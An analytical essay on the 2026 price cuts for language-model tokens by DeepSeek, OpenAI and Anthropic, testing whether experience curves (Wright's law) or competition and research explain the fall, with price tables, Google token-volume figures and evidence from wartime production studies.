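Price cuts in 2026 show how hard it is to separate the effects of efficiency and competition, even for a single model. DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent in late May, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). An unnamed technician told the newspaper that the V4 series needed only 27 percent of its predecessor's computing power. That saving was built into the design before launch, so it does not explain the later price cut.

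OpenAI followed on July 30, and the cuts continued through September. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, compiled a timeline of the two companies' announcements, from which most of these prices come:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens, input/output |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1/$6 to $0.20/$1.20 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50/$15 to $2/$12 |
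| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5/$30 to $4/$20, for three months |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1, replacing Fable 5 | Unchanged at $10/$50; cached input $1 to $0.25 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5, replacing Opus 5 | $5/$25 to $4/$20; cached input $0.50 to $0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20/$1.20 to $0.10/$0.50 |

Woolf estimates that Fable 5.1 cost coding agents 70 to 75 percent less to use than Fable 5, though a blended price would show no change. The saving comes from a lower price for cached input. Agents resend the whole conversation at every step, and Woolf puts cached input at 96 to 99 percent of what they spend on tokens. If that figure is a share of tokens rather than dollars, the saving would be smaller, because each output token costs 50 times as much as a cached input token did on Fable 5.

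OpenAI presented its July price cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chips cut serving costs by 20 percent, and that better speculative decoding made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. If the gains multiply, the new cost is 0.80 ÷ 1.15, or about 70 percent of the old one, which would justify a price cut of about 30 percent. Luna's price fell by 80 percent, which leaves a further 3.5-fold reduction to explain.

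Some of the unexplained reduction may come from efficiency gains that OpenAI did not quantify. OpenAI reports in its engineering post that better distribution of requests across machines "dramatically reduced" serving cost, but gives no number. However, the 15 percent gain came from improving Sol's draft model, and OpenAI does not say that Luna benefited. If it did not, the unexplained reduction is fourfold. If both published gains applied to Luna and there were no others, Luna would have needed a margin of at least 71 percent at launch for the new price to cover its serving cost.

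OpenAI described the efficiency work as applying to the systems behind GPT-5.6 in general, but it cut Luna's price by 80 percent and Terra's by 20 percent, and left Sol's unchanged. Terra's cut happens to match the published saving in serving cost. Luna is in the part of the market with the most low-priced rivals. Willison (2026) noted that the cut took Luna's input price from the same as that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to a fifth of it, below that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Woolf observes that, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* also cited pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models, and noted that the cut came only three weeks after GPT-5.6 was introduced.

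A pricing decision like this can greatly change the measured rate of decline. OpenAI says Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6 percent of their cost per task, roughly a 17-fold fall. At Luna's launch price, the figure would have been about 30 percent, a little over a threefold fall.

Anthropic's explanation for its September price cut was also technical. Woolf quotes the company as saying that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5", and Anthropic said the price reflected this. It announced the model on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the discounted price of its predecessor, and Woolf sees a "clear tit-for-tat" between the companies. Both explanations can be true, since serving costs determine how far a company can cut prices without losing money on each token, while competition affects how much of any saving it passes on to customers.

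### Cheaper tokens, dearer GPUs

The average price that businesses pay also fell. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, found that its customers paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 in early September, a fall of 41 percent (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). An index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54 percent between late May and October, from $2.07 to less than $1 (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*).

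These averages fall when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no provider changes a price. The share of usage on Ramp's platform that went to the most advanced models dropped from 53 to 45 percent between early August and September. Agents also lower the average as their use grows, because they rely heavily on cheap cached input. The indexes therefore overstate the price cuts on any particular model. Margins do seem to differ between companies. In Ramp's data, Anthropic charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI throughout the year, which Ramp's chief economist took as a sign that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power".

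*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell. In the formula, a higher rent raises the cost of every token unless the hardware also produces more tokens. If rents rose 20 percent while token prices halved, for example, the other terms together would have had to improve 2.4-fold.

Lower hourly hardware prices therefore cannot explain the 2026 cuts. Newer chips may still have helped by producing more tokens per hour, and a company that owns its chips or rents them on a long contract does not pay the current market rate. But when chips are scarce, their owners can charge more and keep part of the gain from better technology. A provider that rents at market rates had to cut token prices by using more efficient models and software or by accepting a lower margin. Phillips suspects that much of the reduction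 came out of margins, and describes a widening gap between the industry's costs and its prices, with OpenAI and Anthropic in a price war for market share.

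## Whether accumulated production explains the fall

An experience curve relates the cost of a product to the total number of units that producers have ever made. Each time that total doubles, unit cost falls by the same percentage, which is the learning rate:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how steeply costs fall. With b at 0.32 the learning rate is 20 percent, so the cost is 80 percent of its starting level after one doubling, 64 percent after two and 51 percent after three. Engineers use the same formulas to forecast the cost of products that are not yet mass-produced. For example, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies them to the magnets and lasers for fusion power plants.

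Economists also call the rule Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who showed in 1936 that the cost of building an airplane of a given design fell this way as a factory built more of that design. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright said this happened because workers grew familiar with the process and the materials and got better tools.

For language models, the argument assumes that providers learn to serve tokens more cheaply as they serve more of them, that what they learn on one model carries over to the next, and that prices follow costs. Metavert's *Wright's Law* lists AI inference among the technologies that obey the rule, on the grounds that quantization, distillation and speculative decoding all improve with deployment experience, but it gives no data or fitted curve.

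The main studies of LLM prices do not test the idea either. Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues, Zhu, and Du all relate price to the date, and none of their main estimates includes the number of tokens produced. They measure how much prices fall per year, so finding the fall per doubling of accumulated production requires combining their results with separate figures for output.

### How much output would have to grow

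The website Live in the Future gives solar panels a learning rate of 20 percent, a common benchmark. It concludes that AI inference is improving far faster than solar because inference prices fall tenfold a year and solar prices about 10 percent. But the yearly fall depends on how often output doubles as well as on the saving per doubling. At a 20 percent learning rate, a 10 percent yearly fall means solar capacity doubles about every two years. Token output has been doubling several times a year, so the same learning rate would make token prices fall much faster than panel prices.

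At a learning rate of 20 percent, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the price by 20 percent. Language models would not become ten times cheaper in a year at that rate unless cumulative output grew about 1,280-fold, or 10.3 doublings. If cumulative output grew only tenfold, the learning rate would have to be 50 percent.

| Yearly growth in cumulative output | Fall in cost at a 20% learning rate | Learning rate needed for a fivefold fall | Learning rate needed for a tenfold fall |
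|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1-fold | 38% | 50% |
| 14-fold | 2.3-fold | 34% | 45% |
| 50-fold | 3.5-fold | 25% | 34% |
| 1,280-fold | 10-fold | 14% | 20% |

Google publishes the most useful figures on actual output. According to *I/O 2026* (2026), the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Monthly volume grew about 50-fold in the first year and sevenfold in the second.

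The formula uses cumulative output, which keeps growing quickly for a while after monthly volume slows. Google (2025) reported two monthly totals in between, 980 trillion tokens for July 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion for that October. Interpolating between these figures suggests that Google's cumulative output grew about 14-fold in the year to May 2026. It would have grown about 50-fold in the year before if monthly volume had already been rising at that pace, and less if volume had been rising more slowly.

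An ordinary learning rate of 20 percent would then account for a two- to fourfold fall each year. A tenfold fall with 14-fold growth implies a learning rate of 45 percent, well above the 20 to 30 percent that Metavert gives as typical. The required rate depends on the price estimate, however. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold yearly fall would require 49 percent, while Zhu's 1.7-fold fall would require only 13 percent, so modest learning could explain all of it. Google is also only one company, and its total combines tokens from many products and models.

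### What providers learn by serving tokens

The case for learning is strongest for the software that runs the models. A provider with traffic can see how long requests are, how often they repeat the same opening text and when demand peaks. It can use this to improve its caching, its draft models and the way it spreads requests across machines. OpenAI's savings on GPT-5.6 show that a service can become cheaper to run after launch, although the gains OpenAI quantified total only about 30 percent.

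Higher traffic also makes engineering work more profitable. A change that cuts serving costs by 20 percent saves $200,000 a year for a provider that spends $1 million on serving, and $200 million for one that spends $1 billion. The larger provider has good reason to do more of this work, even if it has learned nothing from serving tokens.

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, examined the records of a large company that made 221 specialty chemicals. Costs were most closely tied to output for products on which the company had run specific projects, especially research into the production process. Production experience had generally neither prompted nor guided that research. Past output mattered because it was related to expected future output, and the more the company expected to produce, the more it could gain by cutting costs.

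If LLM providers behave in the same way, more use lowers costs by funding research. A curve fitted to output alone attributes the savings from research to production, as *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains, and so overstates learning by doing. The usual remedy is a two-factor curve, which includes a separate learning rate for research, but few industries have the data for one.

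This is a serious problem for language models, because much of the fall in price came from research done before a model went on sale. Distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs do not obviously depend on how many tokens a company has served, since a laboratory with no customers could use all of them.

Learning is also likely in chip factories. Studies of memory chips have found that manufacturers' costs fell as they and their foreign rivals produced more. But in Gundlach and colleagues' decomposition, hardware accounts for only about 15 percent of the fall in price on AIME and 21 percent on GPQA, measured on a logarithmic scale. Even if experience in chip-making produced all of the hardware gain, most of the fall would need another explanation.

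### Whether the lessons carry over to the next model

Wright's law originally described one model of airplane built in one plant. The list price of any one LLM, by contrast, barely moves, and a new record low usually comes on the day a different model goes on sale, before that model has served any paying customers. In Epoch AI's price series for models at GPT-4's level on GPQA, six models from five companies set the record in turn. Experience can explain this fall only if lessons carry over from one model to another, and often from one company to another.

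In other industries, experience with one generation of a product sometimes lowers the cost of the next. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) review studies of this effect. One study of memory chips found it in only two of seven cases. Another found that experience carried over between two generations of Lockheed airliners.

Experience with one language model may make another cheaper to run, depending on which component it improves. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of road transport, treats learning as occurring in components such as engines and batteries, so sales of one type of vehicle can make another type cheaper. By analogy, improvements to caching software and chips should carry over between language models, because many models use them. A draft model tuned to predict one large model's output is probably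 much less useful for that large model's successor.

Because models are constantly replaced, it is also unclear what to count as experience. Customers see "GPT-4-level output" as a single product, but a succession of different models has produced it. Experience could be measured by, for example, tokens served, chips built, models trained or money spent on research, and each measure implies a different learning rate. A tenfold fall in price implies a learning rate of 45 percent if the measure is Google's tokens, and 65 percent if it is computing capacity for AI agents, which Epoch AI found had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If the measure were models trained, and their number doubled in a year, the rate would be 90 percent.

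An experience curve can hold even when the product changes. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) fitted this curve to whole industries, including transistors, while acknowledging that a modern transistor performs quite differently from an early one. They required only that the unit of measurement keep the same function. A fixed benchmark score meets that condition reasonably well, except where test questions have leaked into the training data.

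The rapid early fall in the cost of a new ability fits an experience curve better than it fits a constant yearly fall. Suppose that cumulative output is counted separately for each level of ability, and that providers produce the same amount every month. Cumulative output would double between the first month and the second, but the next doublings would take two months, then four, then eight. Cost would therefore fall quickly at first and then more slowly, as Roodman and Bye observed. But they suggest that the reason is an early premium, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

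### Whether price tracks cost

An experience curve describes cost, but the LLM studies measure price. Price may not track cost if providers expect to learn, because selling cheaply at first increases the output they learn from. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes Benkard's study of the aircraft industry, which estimated that manufacturers may sell a new airplane for up to 50 percent less than it costs to build. The price is lower still when rivals have more experience. If the cost of such a plane later halves while its price stays the same, price data will show no learning.

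LLM prices could understate or overstate how fast providers learn. If a provider prices a new model below cost, some of its later savings won't show up in the price. A provider that starts with a high margin and then loses it to competitors will seem to learn faster than it does. In a study of 37 chemical products, Lieberman also found that market concentration strongly influenced when companies passed on the savings from learning.

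### Why the data cannot easily decide

Even perfect cost data might not settle the question, for a reason that the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose price falls by a factor F every year and cumulative output grows by a factor G. Price then follows an exact experience curve, with

b = log F ÷ log G

whether or not output has any effect on cost. If both factors are ten, b is 1 and the learning rate appears to be 50 percent. Any other quantity that grew tenfold a year would fit equally well.

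Nagy and colleagues showed how common this is, using between 10 and 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies. In almost every case production had grown roughly exponentially, and the fitted values of b were close to those from Sahal's formula. They also fitted several formulas to the early years and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but a constant yearly fall, which they call Moore's law, came close behind. Metavert cites research from the same institute as evidence that Wright's law is the more reliable of the two, but doesn't mention how small the difference was.

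*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) showed that an experience curve is easier to distinguish from a time trend when output grows unevenly. Google's figures may allow such a test. If cumulative output grew 50-fold in one year and 14-fold in the next, and the price fell tenfold in the first year, an experience curve would predict a fall of just under fivefold in the second, while a time trend would predict another tenfold fall. But published estimates of the price decline for overlapping periods differ by more than this roughly twofold gap, so they cannot yet show which explanation is right.

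Falling prices also cause output to rise. In his post on the tenfold rule, quoted by Willison (2025), Altman adds that "lower prices lead to much more use". The economist William Nordhaus built a simple model in 2014 to show how this affects an estimated learning rate. Suppose that providers learn nothing from producing tokens, that outside research cuts the price tenfold a year, and that customers respond by using ten times as many tokens. A curve fitted to price and output would then give a learning rate of 50 percent, although the true rate is zero. If demand also doubled each year for unrelated reasons, the estimate would be 41 percent.

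At a National Academies workshop, Nordhaus called the modeling of learning dangerous because it tends to overestimate learning rates. Correcting for the effect of price on demand does not always lower the estimate, however. *Bending the learning curve* made this correction and concluded that the estimate for solar panels should go up. How strongly customers respond to price is also uncertain for LLMs. Fortune (2026) reported in September that cheaper tokens had not brought a rush of demand for the best models.

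### Evidence from wartime production

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied US military production during World War II, when output did not rise steadily with time because orders rose steeply, leveled off and then fell. The military ordered weapons according to what it needed in battle, so lower prices were not the main reason for higher output. Production of Ford's M-20 armored car reached 400 units a month in September 1943, four months after it began, and dropped sharply by the following spring. The labor needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously, which suggests that accumulated production mattered more than current production.

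They modeled the change in cost as the sum of an effect of experience and a steady trend over time, using three sets of data. In the table, their coefficients for experience appear as learning rates:

| Data | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labor hours for 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
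| War Department contract prices | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed about equally. A conventional fit to the labor data, with no time trend, gave a 20 percent fall per doubling of accumulated production, the same as Wright's original figure. Experience therefore lowers costs, but the usual method overstates its effect by including some progress that would have happened anyway.

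If the same equal split applied to LLMs, experience would account for about 3.2-fold of a tenfold yearly fall. With 14-fold growth in output, that is a learning rate of 26 percent, which is in the normal range. But there is no particular reason to expect the same split for LLMs. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs, whereas LLM developers replace their models within months. Boeing, for example, had built only 134 of its 6,981 B-17 bombers when it froze the basic design. The study's measure of experience also includes anything that grew along with a product's output, such as research, so it does not show how much workers learned on the job.

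### What each model predicts if growth slows

The choice between the two explanations matters most for forecasts. Suppose that use and cumulative output have both been growing tenfold a year while the price fell tenfold a year, and that the price is now $1. A time trend and an experience curve fit this history equally well. They continue to agree if use keeps growing at the same pace, but not if it slows:

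| Forecast | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trend, whatever happens to use | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.001 |
| Experience curve, use doubles every year | $0.23 | $0.09 | $0.04 |
| Experience curve, use stays level | $0.30 | $0.18 | $0.13 |

If use stays at its current level, the experience curve still predicts a threefold fall in price in the first year, because that year's output would be more than twice the total from all previous years. In the third year it predicts only a 1.4-fold fall, and its predicted price is by then more than 100 times the price the time trend predicts.

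If costs follow an experience curve, a provider that sells below cost to attract customers lowers its future costs through the extra use. If costs fall only with time, the provider has to recover the loss in some other way.

Growth in the traffic developers send directly to Google's models has already slowed. The investor Tunguz calculated that this traffic rose 52-fold in the year to the end of 2025, and put it at 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports nearly 32 billion by October 2026, less than five times as much. Traffic had risen 40 percent in the latest three months, a pace of about 3.8-fold a year. If growth in the industry's cumulative output slowed to that pace and prices still fell tenfold a year, the implied learning rate would rise from 45 to 70 percent. That would be strong evidence against the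 experience curve, which assumes a constant learning rate.
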